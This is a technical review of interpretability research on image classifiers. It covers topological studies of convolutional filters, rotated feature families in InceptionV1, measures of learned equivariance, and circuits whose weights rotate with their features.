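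| Account | Images | Layer 1: circle appears | Layer 1: circle breaks up | Layer 2: circle appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson | grey | 400 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Carlsson and Gabrielsson | grey | 200 | about 900 | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| Carlsson | not stated | visible at 400 and 500 | by 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson | colour | 300 | 500, returns at 1,500 | 1,000 |

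The two papers describe the same design, grey images and stretch of training, and may well describe the same graphs, but the circle lasts about 100 iterations in one and about 700 in the other. For grey images, both papers report that the circle forms in the first layer, gives way to something more complex, and then emerges in the second layer. According to Carlsson and Gabrielsson, the patches that replace the first-layer circle look more like those of the secondary circles.

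In his blog post, Carlsson hypothesizes that the second layer has "taken over" edge detection from the first, which has moved on to more complex patches. The companion paper similarly suggests that the second layer is compensating for changes in the first. Neither describes an experiment to test this, such as holding the first layer fixed and checking whether the second still develops a circle. The idea also fits the colour networks poorly, because their first layer regains the circle at 1,500 iterations, after the second layer has acquired it.

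The researchers also processed the first and second layers differently, which complicates comparisons between them. For the first layer, they used every filter, with Mapper settings of (30, 3) for grey images and (33, 2) for colour. For the second layer, with grey images, they discarded half of the filters at k = 15 and used settings of (70, 2). With colour images, they discarded 70% at k = 100 and used (60, 2). Some of the apparent delay in the second layer could come from these differences.

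### A repeat with barcodes

Eight years later, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo, Rucco and Paluzo-Hidalgo (2026) repeated the small-network experiments in *Persistent Entropy as a Detector of Phase Transitions*, computing a barcode every 100 iterations. They object that the original evidence depends on reading a barcode by eye at a point in training chosen afterwards, with no rule for telling a real loop from sampling noise.

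Their alternative is a single number for each barcode. They divide each bar's lifetime by the total lifetime of all the bars, which gives weights p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1, and compute the persistent entropy:

−Σ p_i log p_i

The entropy is zero when there is only one bar and highest when many bars have equal lengths. A fall in entropy during training means a few loops are coming to dominate.

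The repeat on the first layer for MNIST used 100 networks and the original k = 200 and p = 0.3. A dominant loop emerged at around iteration 300. With all bars shorter than 0.15 discarded, the entropy dropped to zero within about 500 iterations, so a single loop remained, in agreement with the 2018 result. But a second loop appeared at about iteration 6,000 and lasted until training ended at 10,000, and the entropy settled near 0.5. Two bars with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 have this entropy, so the second bar must be about a quarter as long as the first. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson reported only one loop after 40,000 iterations. The repeat has no Mapper graphs to identify the patterns on the second loop.

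The second layer on MNIST shows the opposite trend. A few loops dominate at the start, before accuracy has risen much, and many loops of similar length later replace them. This is consistent with the earlier failure to confirm a single circle in that layer. Because a prominent loop can exist before a network has learned much, it is harder to treat one as a sign of learning.

The colour results differ more. Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues trained 60 CIFAR-10 networks for 20,000 iterations and found that the first layer meets their criterion only from about iteration 11,100, after accuracy has levelled off. The original Mapper graphs had shown a circle at iteration 300. Their strict criterion may explain part of the gap, since it requires the three longest bars to account for more than 99% of the total lifetime. They also discarded most of the filters first, while the original graphs included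 all of them. Still, they describe the early barcodes as noisy and say the loops become clear only when the network has nearly converged.

In the second layer, the loops are clearest between about 1,200 and 5,700 iterations and then fade. The original paper reported a circle there after 100,000 iterations, with the same k and p. The networks in the repeat trained for only a fifth as long, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but they leave it unclear whether the second-layer circle is stable.

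The new method still depends on human judgement. The researchers chose the minimum bar length and the maximum number of dominant loops after looking at the barcodes, then fitted the remaining thresholds to the same data. Their results show when a barcode becomes simpler, but they did not compare the filters with random points, so it is unclear how often chance would produce an equally simple barcode.

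This repeat covers only the two small designs. No later study appears to have published barcodes or Mapper graphs to test for these circles in another large image network. In their 2023 survey, Ballester and colleagues discuss the two original papers and a follow-up on new kinds of layer. The only other work they list that applies Mapper to weights is a 2021 study by Gabella of networks without convolutions. *Convolutional Persistence as a Remedy to Neural Model Analysis* applies persistent homology to convolutional filters, but to measure how well a network generalises.

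*Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* (2020) offers some support from outside topology. It fitted a formula for oriented patterns to every filter in the classifiers VGG16, AlexNet and ResNet50, and found generally small errors at every layer, so oriented filters are not limited to the VGG family. But the fit treats each filter separately, so it cannot show whether the filters of a layer cover all orientations or form a loop. *CNN Filter DB* (2022) catalogues the 3 × 3 filters of many trained networks, some with more than a million each, which is enough data for a wider topological test.

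### What the authors take the graphs to show

Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson think these graphs show each layer's role in the network, as well as describing its weights.

Because training is random, two networks with the same design and the same images end up with different weights, and some of their filters are accidents. Inspecting filters one at a time does not reliably distinguish these from the filters that matter. A pattern that recurs throughout a layer and across many separately trained networks is unlikely to be an accident. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson conclude that understanding how networks function is a data analysis problem in which the density of a feature is clearly relevant. On this view, the dense part of a layer's filter population summarizes what the layer detects, and comparing the summaries of successive layers shows how their roles differ.

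Carlsson and Gabrielsson's main example is VGG16, whose early layers contain edges at all orientations. Lines appear in layer 4, and bullseyes and crossed lines appear later. They say this demonstrates "with precision" how higher layers encode more abstract features. They compare it to the visual system of mammals, in which the primary visual cortex detects edges and lines and later areas detect more complex shapes. Carlsson makes the strongest claim in the blog post, arguing that topology can explain, in broad outline, how a network carries out its computations. A follow-up post, Data Science Central's *Going Deeper*, lists understanding how a network performs a classification task as the first benefit of the work.

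The match with the visual cortex is the main outside support for this reading, and it is strongest for the first layer, whose filters act directly on the image. For deeper layers, the argument also assumes that a bullseye in a layer's weights means the layer detects bullseyes in the image. The researchers did not test this by recording what the units in those layers respond to. VGG19 also complicates the idea of a fixed progression, since a pattern that dominates the last convolutional layer of VGG16 is already dominant at layer 5 of VGG19.

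The two researchers also built the circle into networks to test whether the networks learned faster or generalised better. *Topological Deep Learning* (2021) extends this idea with layers whose weights are fixed in advance to patches from the primary circle or the Klein bottle. It justifies the Klein bottle layers by describing the trained weights as "exactly the high-density image patches" found in 2008. This claim is stronger than the original results support, because the bullseyes, the crossed lines and the strange circle all lie outside the Klein bottle model.

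## Rotated copies of one feature, tested unit by unit

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson worked from the weights alone, while Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) started from the units in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*. In InceptionV1, the image classifier from *Zoom In*, they found many units that detect the same feature at different orientations. When the image turns, the responses should pass from one unit in such a family to the next. Researchers can test this directly, whereas a ring of filters in a Mapper graph does not by itself imply that the responses will shift this way.

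### Equivariance in ten curve detectors

The technical name for this behaviour is equivariance. Let x be an image, f a function that turns an image into responses, and g a transformation such as a rotation. Then f is equivariant if

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

for every image and every transformation in a chosen set. The symbol g has a different job on each side. On the left it transforms the image, and on the right it transforms the responses, in a way that one has to specify. If g leaves the responses as they were, the equation becomes f(g · x) = f(x) and f is invariant, so invariance is a special case of equivariance.

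Convolution is the standard example. Shifting the image a few pixels to the right also shifts each channel's grid of responses to the right, apart from complications at the borders and in layers that shrink the grid. The layer's design guarantees this for shifts but not for rotations.

Olah and colleagues apply the definition to ten curve detectors. They choose one position in the image and collect the ten responses there:

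f(x) = (curve₁(x), curve₂(x), …, curve₁₀(x))

Here g rotates the image around that position, and it acts on the responses by reordering them. Suppose the units prefer curves at 0°, 36°, 72° and so on up to 324°, and a curve at 72° produces the responses

(0, 2, 9, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

Rotating the image by 36° moves the curve to 108°, and the responses become

(0, 0, 2, 9, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

Every number has moved along one place, and ten such steps restore the original list. But a rotation of 18° puts the curve halfway between two preferred orientations, and the responses might be (0, 0, 6, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), which is not a reordering of the original list. So even an ideal family of ten is exactly equivariant only for multiples of 36°. Olah and colleagues say that the real units satisfy the definition at least approximately.

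The ReLU helps explain why the network needs separate units for this. Turning a light-to-dark edge by 180° gives its negative, so without a ReLU a single unit could represent both edges, responding with 5 to one and −5 to the other. The ReLU turns −5 into 0, so the reversed edge needs its own unit. Bökman and Kahl (2023) prove the general rule in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*. If applying an invertible linear map to a layer's values before the ReLU has the same effect as applying another after it, the two maps must be the same, and can only reorder the units and rescale them by positive amounts.

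### The families in InceptionV1

Olah and colleagues found families linked by several kinds of transformation.

| Feature | What changes from unit to unit | When the pattern repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Curves | orientation | after 360° |
| Fine texture on one side, coarse on the other | orientation | after 360° |
| Edges and lines | orientation | after 180° |
| Hatch textures | orientation | after 90° |
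| One hue surrounded by its opposite | hue | after a full turn of the colour wheel |
| Opposite hues on either side of a boundary | hue and orientation | after 180° in both at once |
| Circles | size, usually from layer to layer | never |
| Dog snouts, S-curves, a human beside an animal | left and right | after two reflections |

How far a feature must turn before it repeats depends on its symmetry. A line looks the same after a 180° turn, but a curve bends the other way. The edge detectors also repeat after 180°, so they must respond to an edge whichever side is darker. On the primary circle, a half turn swaps an edge's light and dark sides, and only a full turn restores the patch. The orientations form a circle whether the family repeats after 180° or 360°, so counting loops cannot distinguish the two cases.

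The colour contrast units vary in hue and orientation. Each detects one hue on one side of a boundary and the opposite hue on the other. Moving halfway around the colour wheel swaps the two hues, and so does turning the image by 180°. In the notation of Olah and colleagues, (hue + 180°, orientation) = (hue, orientation + 180°). Adding 180° to both angles therefore gives the same pattern. The Klein bottle of image patches has a similar rule, except that one of its angles also reverses direction. Neither angle reverses here, so these patterns would form a torus if hue and orientation varied continuously.

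Rotated copies are common in the early layers. In the middle layers they become less prominent, and left-right mirrored pairs become common, such as detectors for dog heads facing left and right. Olah and colleagues also include looser families, such as detectors for dog heads with short and long snouts, where no simple operation on the image turns one kind of head into the other. Some families have "holes", where an expected transformed copy is missing. Even in a complete family, one unit may have slightly different connections from the others, so treating them all as copies could hide an exception.

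The researchers found these families by looking through units by hand, so they could have seen the patterns they hoped to see. To check, they trained a new network in which half the units had 16 rotated copies by design and the other half were invariant to rotation. Its accuracy was very poor because they made no effort to tune it, but it still developed detectors for curves, object boundaries and oriented fur like those in InceptionV1. This supports the idea that these features naturally come in rotated sets, but it is weaker evidence about how closely the copies in an ordinary network match.

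### Testing whether a unit detects curves

Cammarata and other members of the team examined the ten curve detectors in more detail. All ten are in layer 3b, and much of the work concerned one of them, unit 379.

They began with feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an image to make a unit respond as strongly as possible. The result was always a curve, even when they also optimised the images to differ from one another. This makes it unlikely that the unit responds to something that accompanies curves in photographs. It is also evidence against a second, unrelated feature that the unit responds to equally strongly, as in the unit that responds to both cat faces and cars. But feature visualisation only finds the images that produce the strongest responses, and a unit could behave differently when it responds weakly.

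To study the unit's full range of responses, the researchers used images from the training data. Unit 379 responds in only about 11% of cases, and strong responses are much rarer than weak ones, so they took equal numbers of images from each band of response strength. Cammarata sorted these images, more than 800 in all, by hand without seeing the unit's responses. He used four groups: curves at the unit's preferred orientation, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves more than 45° away from that orientation. The labels matched the responses closely. The strongest responses came from clear curves, and the most negative values before the ReLU came from curves facing the wrong way.

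The weak responses are harder to interpret. Many came from images that Cammarata had labelled as having no curve. When the researchers weighted each response by its strength and by how often it occurs, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's average output. They attribute at least part of the remainder to labelling errors. To see what in an image drives the unit, they multiplied the responses of the previous layer by the unit's weights, and they found faint curves in many of the images labelled as having none. Many of the images that excite the unit most are of clocks, and the same method can show whether the unit is responding to the curve of the rim or to something else about the clock. However, the method relies on the network's own earlier features to locate the curves, so it is less independent than a person's label.

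For more control, the researchers drew simple curves of varying radius and orientation. Some of these raised the unit's response to 24 standard deviations above its average on real images. A bare curve contains no clocks, fur or wheels, so the unit does not need any of them to respond. Changing the curve's colour or filling in the shape made little difference. The researchers also drew angles to check whether the unit would respond to any shape with the right orientation. It responded when either side of an angle lined up with part of its preferred curve, and most strongly when both did. Rounding the corner raised the response further.

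The drawings also showed that the unit responds partially to straight edges within a narrow range of orientations, and that barely visible changes in a curve can shift its response by several standard deviations. "Detects curves" is therefore a good but inexact description of the unit.

None of these experiments establishes that the ten units belong together. To test that, the researchers rotated images that strongly activate one unit and recorded all ten responses. Each unit responded most near its preferred orientation and less on either side, and as one response faded another rose, as the definition requires. This rules out that the units detect ten different objects that happen to contain curves at different angles, because rotating the same image activates them in turn.

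The coverage is uneven, with two large gaps between preferred orientations and some smaller ones. Other units in the layer, which respond to curves at two orientations, help fill these gaps. The curve detectors in the previous layer, 3a, also respond weakly to a curve turned by 180°, but those in 3b do not. The weights that build the 3b curve detectors from those in 3a provide separate evidence.

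### Measuring whole networks

Testing ten units this thoroughly took months, so other researchers have looked for measurements that cover a whole network. In an early example, *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) fitted a map that converts a layer's responses to an image into its responses to a transformed version of that image.

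Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, avoid fitting a map by using very small transformations. They rotate the image by an angle t, run the network, rotate the output back by the same angle, and measure how quickly the result changes as t moves away from zero:

L f(x) = d/dt [ g_t⁻¹ · f(g_t · x) ] at t = 0

If f is equivariant, the two rotations cancel and the derivative is zero. The local equivariance error is the average squared size of the derivative, divided by the number of outputs.

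Across 410 image classifiers, more accurate networks tended to have lower equivariance errors, for both rotations and shifts. Convolutional networks were no more equivariant than other designs of similar accuracy. Gruver and colleagues trace much of the error to aliasing, which happens when a layer produces detail too fine for its grid of positions. The detail then appears as a false, coarser pattern that moves by the wrong amount when the image moves.

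We can learn little about the curve detectors from this result. A classifier's final output is a list of scores with no grid to rotate back, so the method measures invariance to tiny rotations there. For layers inside the network, Gruver and colleagues' printed code rotates each channel's grid back but never swaps channels. Rotating the image moves the curve family's strong response to a different channel, which counts as an error when each channel is compared with itself.

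Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) raise this objection in *Measuring Learned Equivariance* and show how badly the local error can mislead. They built a network for sets of points that is exactly equivariant to rotation. A version of the local error gave it a score of 0.9999, worse than the 0.2518 for an untrained network. The untrained network did well because its output barely changes whatever the input. They propose comparing the pattern of similarities between images before and after the rotation. Swapping channels does not alter those similarities, so an exactly equivariant layer of this kind gets a perfect score, but a perfect score does not guarantee equivariance. With this measure, they found that training on rotated images usually makes ordinary networks more equivariant.

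Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, designed a measurement closer to the way the curve family works. For each channel c, they search the layer for the channel c′ that best matches it after a rotation:

equivariance of c = max over c′ of similarity( f(g · x)_c , (g · f(x))_c′ )

The similarity is a correlation between two grids of responses. The invariance test compares channel c only with itself and does not rotate its grid.

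Bruintjes and colleagues trained a seven-layer network on handwritten digits and tested it with rotations of 90°, 180° and 270°. In the early and middle layers, equivariance was much higher than invariance, so the network had learned rotated copies in separate channels more than single features that ignore rotation. Equivariance then fell with depth. Training on rotated digits made a clear difference only near the end of the network. They also tested classifiers trained on ImageNet, including Inception-v3, a successor of InceptionV1, and again found early features that were equivariant but not invariant. This agrees with what Olah and colleagues saw by eye. But the measurement is lenient, because it takes the best match among many channels and lets several channels choose the same partner.

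*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) reports a similar trend in another classifier, ResNet-18. Its equivariance score starts at about 0.95 and declines with depth, while invariance rises from 0.11 to 0.34. The rotations were at most 15° and were combined with small shifts and changes of size, so these scores are weak evidence about large rotations. Schlesinger and colleagues add that the equivariance score misses equivariance that works by mixing channels.

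*Bridging tuning and invariance with equivariant neuronal representations* examines how the visual cortex of mice responds to rotated images. Hoeller, Zhong and colleagues (2025) describe the recordings in *Calcium imaging data for "Equivariant neuronal populations enable simultaneous tuning and invariance"*. Three mice saw 92 objects at 15 orientations and in two views. Across four visual areas, the populations of neurons were simultaneously sensitive to orientation and invariant to it, with more invariance in the higher areas. Invariance also rose from layer to layer in common convolutional networks, but the researchers concluded that these networks are not rotation-equivariant.

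This doesn't mean that brains in general are more equivariant than networks. *Rotation Equivariance in Primate IT Cortex* (2024) found only weak evidence of equivariance in the inferior temporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects. The most equivariant part of the neural responses was no more equivariant than a deep network, or even the raw pixels. But the study rotated objects in three dimensions, which is a harder test than rotating a flat picture.

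### How one family can be equivariant when its layer is not

The results of the mouse study and the curve experiments can both be right, because a layer is equivariant only if a rule predicts how the responses of all its units change. In layer 3b, rotating the image may do little more than reorder the responses of the curve family. But if no rule predicts the other units' responses after the rotation, no rule works for the whole layer.

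A layer-wide average can also hide a family. Layer 3b has 480 channels. Suppose the ten curve detectors each have a perfect match, with a score of 1, and the other 470 channels average 0.3. The layer's average is then (10 × 1 + 470 × 0.3) / 480, or about 0.31, barely above the 0.3 it would be without the curve family. The test angle also matters, because with ten evenly spaced units a 90° rotation is two and a half steps, so the response falls between two units and there is no exact match.

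In one experiment, Schlesinger and colleagues applied two fixed filters to every possible 4 × 4 image of black and white pixels, and scored how well the responses before and after a rotation determine each other. A bullseye-like filter, which compares a pixel with its surroundings, scored a perfect 1 at every quarter turn. A filter for left-to-right gradients scored 1 at 180°, where its response only changes sign, but about 0.20 at 90°. After a quarter turn, its response depends on the original image's top-to-bottom gradient, which the filter did not measure before the rotation. A layer with filters for both gradients would pass the test, as would a ReLU layer with filters for all four directions.

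Ordinary training does little to make a network learn every member of a rotated family. Photographs are usually upright, so a classifier can do well without treating an upside-down house like an upright one. But a mirrored photograph usually still looks natural and shows the same kind of object, and training commonly includes mirrored copies. This would explain why mirrored pairs remain common in the middle layers after rotated families have become less prominent.

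The work on reflections supports this account. Bökman and Kahl trained the classifier VGG11 to give the same answer for an image and its mirror image. Every kernel in its first layer was nearly left-right symmetric or had a mirrored twin. Training on mirrored images without that explicit requirement produced the same structure, but with less exact twins.

Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, prove more generally that if a whole network is exactly equivariant, then some choice of weights that computes the same function makes every layer equivariant too. The theorem assumes that, apart from unused or duplicate units, the function determines the weights up to symmetries such as reordering the units. Whether this assumption holds for deep ReLU networks is still open. They also trained small fully connected classifiers with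 an added penalty for treating mirrored images differently. In one of them, the first layer had a median error of 0.077 for left-right reflection and 0.48 for up-down reflection, which the penalty did not cover.

A network can also give consistent answers without a complete family. Bökman and Kahl describe a case in which an important feature always appears at several orientations in the same image. The rim of a wheel, for example, contains curves at every angle, so a network with only one curve detector could recognise it however the wheel is turned.

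Complete families can still be useful. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) compares versions of ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, trained from scratch on nine image collections. Building rotated copies of features into the network to make it equivariant to quarter turns raised average accuracy by 10.26 percentage points. Showing the standard network rotated copies of its training images instead lowered accuracy by 7.71 points.

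## Circuits whose weights rotate with their features

The ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 respond to the same shape at different angles. They could do this by different methods, so we have to compare the weights that feed them to find out whether they work in the same way. Olah and colleagues found that in many parts of InceptionV1 the weights rotate with the feature, so a single pattern of weights can explain a whole family of features. They call circuits with this property equivariant.

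### A rule about relations between units

An ordinary convolutional layer obeys a similar rule for shifts. The weight from unit a at one position to unit b at another depends only on the offset between the two positions, so moving both by the same amount changes nothing:

W((x₁, y₁, a) → (x₂, y₂, b)) = W((x₁ + Δx, y₁ + Δy, a) → (x₂ + Δx, y₂ + Δy, b))

Olah and colleagues generalise this to any transformation T:

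W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

If T is a quarter turn, T(a) is the unit that detects a's feature turned by 90°. If an early detector for vertical edges excites a later detector for vertical lines, the early detector for horizontal edges should excite the later detector for horizontal lines by the same amount. The layer's design enforces only the rule for shifts, so any agreement under rotation has to come from training.

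Take n early units a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ and n later units b₀, b₁, …, bₙ₋₁, each set with preferred orientations 360°/n apart. Let T be a rotation by one step, which sends aᵢ to aᵢ₊₁ and bⱼ to bⱼ₊₁, with the numbering starting again at 0 after n − 1. For the moment, treat each connection as a single number. Stepping back i times gives

W(aᵢ → bⱼ) = W(aᵢ₋₁ → bⱼ₋₁) = … = W(a₀ → bⱼ₋ᵢ)

The weight depends only on the difference j − i, so the n² connections have at most n different values. Write w_d for the weight at difference d. For four curve detectors 90° apart, the weights are:

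| | Early 0° | Early 90° | Early 180° | Early 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later 0° | w₀ | w₃ | w₂ | w₁ |
| Later 90° | w₁ | w₀ | w₃ | w₂ |
| Later 180° | w₂ | w₁ | w₀ | w₃ |
| Later 270° | w₃ | w₂ | w₁ | w₀ |

The matrix is circulant, meaning that each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. In InceptionV1, w₀ is positive and w₂ is negative, so early curve detectors excite later ones of the same orientation and inhibit those of the opposite orientation.

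The early units respond weakly to a curve turned by 180°, but the later units do not respond to it at all, and the negative w₂ may explain why. Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) call these weak responses "echoes" in *Curve Detectors*. Suppose w₀ = 4, w₁ = w₃ = −1 and w₂ = −2 (invented values), and a curve at 0° produces the early responses (9, 0, 3, 0), where the 3 is an echo. The later units then receive (30, −12, −6, −12), and the ReLU removes the negative values, leaving (30, 0, 0, 0) with no echo.

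Turning the curve by 90° changes the early responses to (0, 9, 0, 3) and the later ones to (0, 30, 0, 0), so the reordering in the early layer carries over to the later one. If the weight from early 90° to later 90° were 2 instead of 4, the later 90° unit would receive only 12, and the family would respond less to curves at 90° than at the other angles.

This link between the matrix and the responses is exact. Bökman and Kahl write the condition for a layer to be equivariant as

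ρ₂(g) W = W ρ₁(g)

where ρ₁(g) and ρ₂(g) describe what the transformation g does to the earlier and later responses. When both simply move every response along by one place, the matrices that satisfy the condition are exactly the circulant ones, a fact that *On Universality Classes of Equivariant Networks* (2025) uses to describe one-dimensional convolution. A circulant matrix is in effect a convolution around the circle of orientations.

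### The grid inside each connection

Each entry in the matrix is really a grid of weights, one for each relative position. Between the curve detectors the grids are 5 × 5. Turning an image also moves the surroundings of every point in it, so the grid has to turn too. If R rotates a grid by one step, the full rule is

W(T(a) → T(b)) = R · W(a → b)

In the four-unit example, the four grids that start from a₀ determine all sixteen, so 100 numbers replace 400.

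*Zoom In* describes the grid of weights connecting an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation. The positive weights form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The later detector therefore responds when the early one detects short pieces of curve at several points along a longer curve. When the two detectors have opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. When their orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve that fits the early detector better. The same patterns appear in rotated form for later detectors at other orientations.

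A quarter turn maps a 5 × 5 grid exactly onto itself. The full family of ten would need turns of about 36°, which move most weights between grid positions, so the rule can hold only approximately. The preferred orientations of the ten units are also unevenly spaced, so no small rotation maps the whole family onto itself. Olah and colleagues chose these four because their clean weights and even spacing make the pattern easy to see.

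The grids involve another approximation. Many of these units sit behind a bottleneck, a step that first combines the input channels into fewer channels. To get a single grid for each pair of units, the researchers multiply the weights of both steps and ignore the ReLU between them. The resulting grid is a weighted sum of several spatial filters, so it is not a point in the layer's filter population.

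### Oriented units from unoriented inputs

The simplest equivariant circuits have input units that respond the same way at every orientation. For these units T(a) = a, so the rule becomes W(a → T(b)) = R · W(a → b), and rotating one grid per input unit gives the weights to every output.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in layer 3a of InceptionV1 that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. They often respond where an object in focus meets a blurred background. The network could build these units from inputs that already have an orientation or from unoriented inputs at different positions.

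The weights mostly support the view that the inputs are unoriented. Most input units to one high-low frequency detector fall into two groups, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. One group excites the detector from the left and inhibits it from the right, and the other does the reverse. The other high-low frequency detectors have the same two groups of inputs, but with the excitation and inhibition in different places.

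To check that these groups were real, the researchers approximated all the weights with two shared factors:

W(i → b) ≈ hᵢ · S_b + lᵢ · S′_b

Here hᵢ and lᵢ are non-negative numbers that give input unit i's share in each factor, and they are the same for every detector. The grids S_b and S′_b differ between detectors. The calculation makes no reference to texture or orientation. In tests on artificial wave patterns, one factor responded to fine waves and the other to coarse ones, mostly regardless of orientation. The two grids are nearly opposites, so where fine texture excites a detector, coarse texture inhibits it. The positions at which a detector receives input from the two factors therefore set its orientation.

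This is stronger evidence than a pattern found only by eye. Similar detectors also appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. The bottleneck in InceptionV1 might help produce such clean factors, but similar ones also appear in networks without it.

One input unit fits the pattern less well. It acts like another fine-texture unit, even though it detects a contrast between textures. That contrast gives it some spatial structure, so one would expect it to excite a high-low detector along a stripe down the middle.

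### Unoriented units from oriented inputs

A circuit can also do the reverse and combine a rotated family into a unit without an orientation. Then T(b) = b, so the rule becomes W(T(a) → b) = R · W(a → b).

A unit that responds to a purple spot surrounded by green receives input from colour contrast units, which respond to green on one side and purple on the other. A contrast unit that prefers green on the left and purple on the right should excite the spot unit from the left edge of the spot, where the colours have that arrangement. It should inhibit the spot unit from the right edge, where the same response would mean that green lies inside the spot. A contrast unit that prefers green above purple needs the same weights rotated by a quarter turn. Olah and colleagues found this arrangement in InceptionV1. The high-low detectors have the same pattern with inputs and outputs exchanged.

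Circle detectors are wired in a similar way. A circle contains a curve at every orientation, and each curve detector excites the circle detector from the place on the rim where its curve belongs. In InceptionV1, this pattern appears in small circle detectors in layer 3a and large ones in layer 4a, so the weights repeat across sizes as well as orientations.

In the early layers, one family of line-like units feeds both a small circle detector and a detector for lines that spread out from a point. Along any spoke running outwards from the centre, line units at right angles to the spoke excite the circle detector, and line units parallel to it excite the diverging-line detector. The weights rotate in both cases, but the detectors differ because they pair the orientations with different positions.

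The transformation can also be a reflection. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads in two mirrored pathways that run through several layers and inhibit each other, and later units respond to both directions. In the mirrored part, the matrix is only 2 × 2, with one value for units tuned to the same direction and another for units tuned to opposite directions.

In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reports that removing the unit for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals that face right. Removing a unit tests what it does more directly than inspecting its weights, though Olah gives no figure for the size of the effect.

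### Oriented units from oriented inputs

When both layers contain rotated families, as with the early and later curve detectors, neither T(a) = a nor T(b) = b holds, so the rule does not simplify. The whole weight matrix matters, and its structure is easy to miss until one sorts the units by orientation.

Weights also rotate with hue in colour circuits. Each unit in one set responds to a spot of one hue surrounded by the opposite hue, and the next layer has a similar set. The early unit of the same hue excites each later unit, and units of slightly different hues inhibit it. Weights between units of very different hues are inhibitory in the early layers but close to zero in the later ones. When the units are ordered around the colour wheel, the weights form a circulant matrix with a positive diagonal and negative values beside it. Olah and colleagues again chose units with simple connections.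 Other units respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, and have more complicated weights.

A circuit can be equivariant for one property and invariant for another. Colour contrast units vary in both hue and orientation, while the line detectors they feed vary only in orientation. Contrasts between the colours above and below a line excite a horizontal line detector, whatever those colours are, and contrasts between left and right inhibit it. Rotating both the contrast and the line rotates the grid of weights between them but otherwise leaves it unchanged. Changing only the hue doesn't change the weights.

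Boundary detectors in the layer after the high-low detectors allow another check of the rule. One of them detects vertical boundaries and responds in the same way whichever side has the finer texture. A half turn T leaves this unit's feature b unchanged, so T(b) = b, and the grids from a "fine on the left" unit and a "fine on the right" unit should be half turns of each other. In InceptionV1, both kinds of unit excite the boundary detector along a vertical line, which a half turn leaves unchanged. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* shows similar matches for three other boundary detectors.

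### Curve detection rebuilt by hand

If the weights are readable, someone who has read them should be able to write a circuit that does the same job. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this for the curve detectors.

They first traced the original circuit back towards the image. The earliest units detect small oriented edges. Later layers combine these into rough lines, then into cleaner lines and early curves, and finally into the curve detectors of layer 3b. At each step, the positive weights follow the path of the line or curve that the later unit detects. The circuit has around 50,000 weights, but because most of its families consist of rotated copies, there is about 50 times less to explain.

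The researchers then built a new circuit without copying the trained weights. According to Olah, it has hundreds of units in five layers, and a small Python program set its weights. To compare it with the original, they drew curves with many radii and orientations and recorded how strongly the artificial and natural curve detectors responded. The artificial detectors' responses approximated those of the natural ones across the range of radii and orientations.

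So the method they describe is enough to detect drawn curves. This is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 uses only that method, because quite different weights can respond similarly to simple drawings. The hand-built circuit is also less robust to changes in colour and texture. The many small, unexplained weights in the natural circuit may account for some of this difference.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) finds the same sequence from contrasts to lines to curves outside convolutional networks, in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. Colour contrast features combine into a line detector, line detectors combine into a simple curve detector, and curves and lines together form a more complex one. Because the analysis follows one curve feature, it does not show whether the transformer's weights rotate from one orientation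 to the next.

### A network that has to obey the rule

Engineers can also build the weight rule into a network. A group convolution shares weights across a chosen set of transformations, such as rotations, just as an ordinary convolution shares one set of weights across all positions.

Olah and colleagues trained a network that works this way, with 16 rotated copies of half its units built in. The copies are 22.5° apart. Two sets of 16 have 256 connections between them, but only 16 are free to vary. In the layer that corresponds to 3b, the researchers found curve, boundary and fur detectors, as well as detectors for "divots", sharp curves that stick out from a surface.

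The families that this network shares with InceptionV1 support the account of the features more than the account of the weights, because this network's design forces its weights to rotate regardless of what the features are.

Its accuracy was also very poor, and a well-tuned network might develop somewhat different features. Built-in rotation does not necessarily reduce accuracy, since it improved the ConvNeXt classifiers in *Benefit of Structured Representations*.

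Shahverdi and colleagues offer their theorem about equivariant networks as a mathematical explanation for symmetric weights in ordinary training. The theorem explains mirrored weights better than rotated ones, because it assumes the whole network is exactly equivariant, and ordinary training does little to make a classifier equivariant to rotation. Early layers develop rotated weights anyway, for reasons that are only partly understood. One likely reason is that edges and curves occur at every angle even in upright photographs.

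### Orientation as a continuous quantity

The gaps between the ten curve detectors are a problem for the circulant account if each unit is a separate feature, but less of a problem if the units are samples from a continuous range of orientations. The weight between two units can then depend on the angle between their preferred orientations, however unevenly the units are spaced.

Two later analyses of InceptionV1 support this view. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to express a layer's responses as combinations of a few features from a large set. Some of these features closely match the known curve detectors. Others respond to curves at orientations that no single unit detects, so the layer does represent some of the missing angles across several units.

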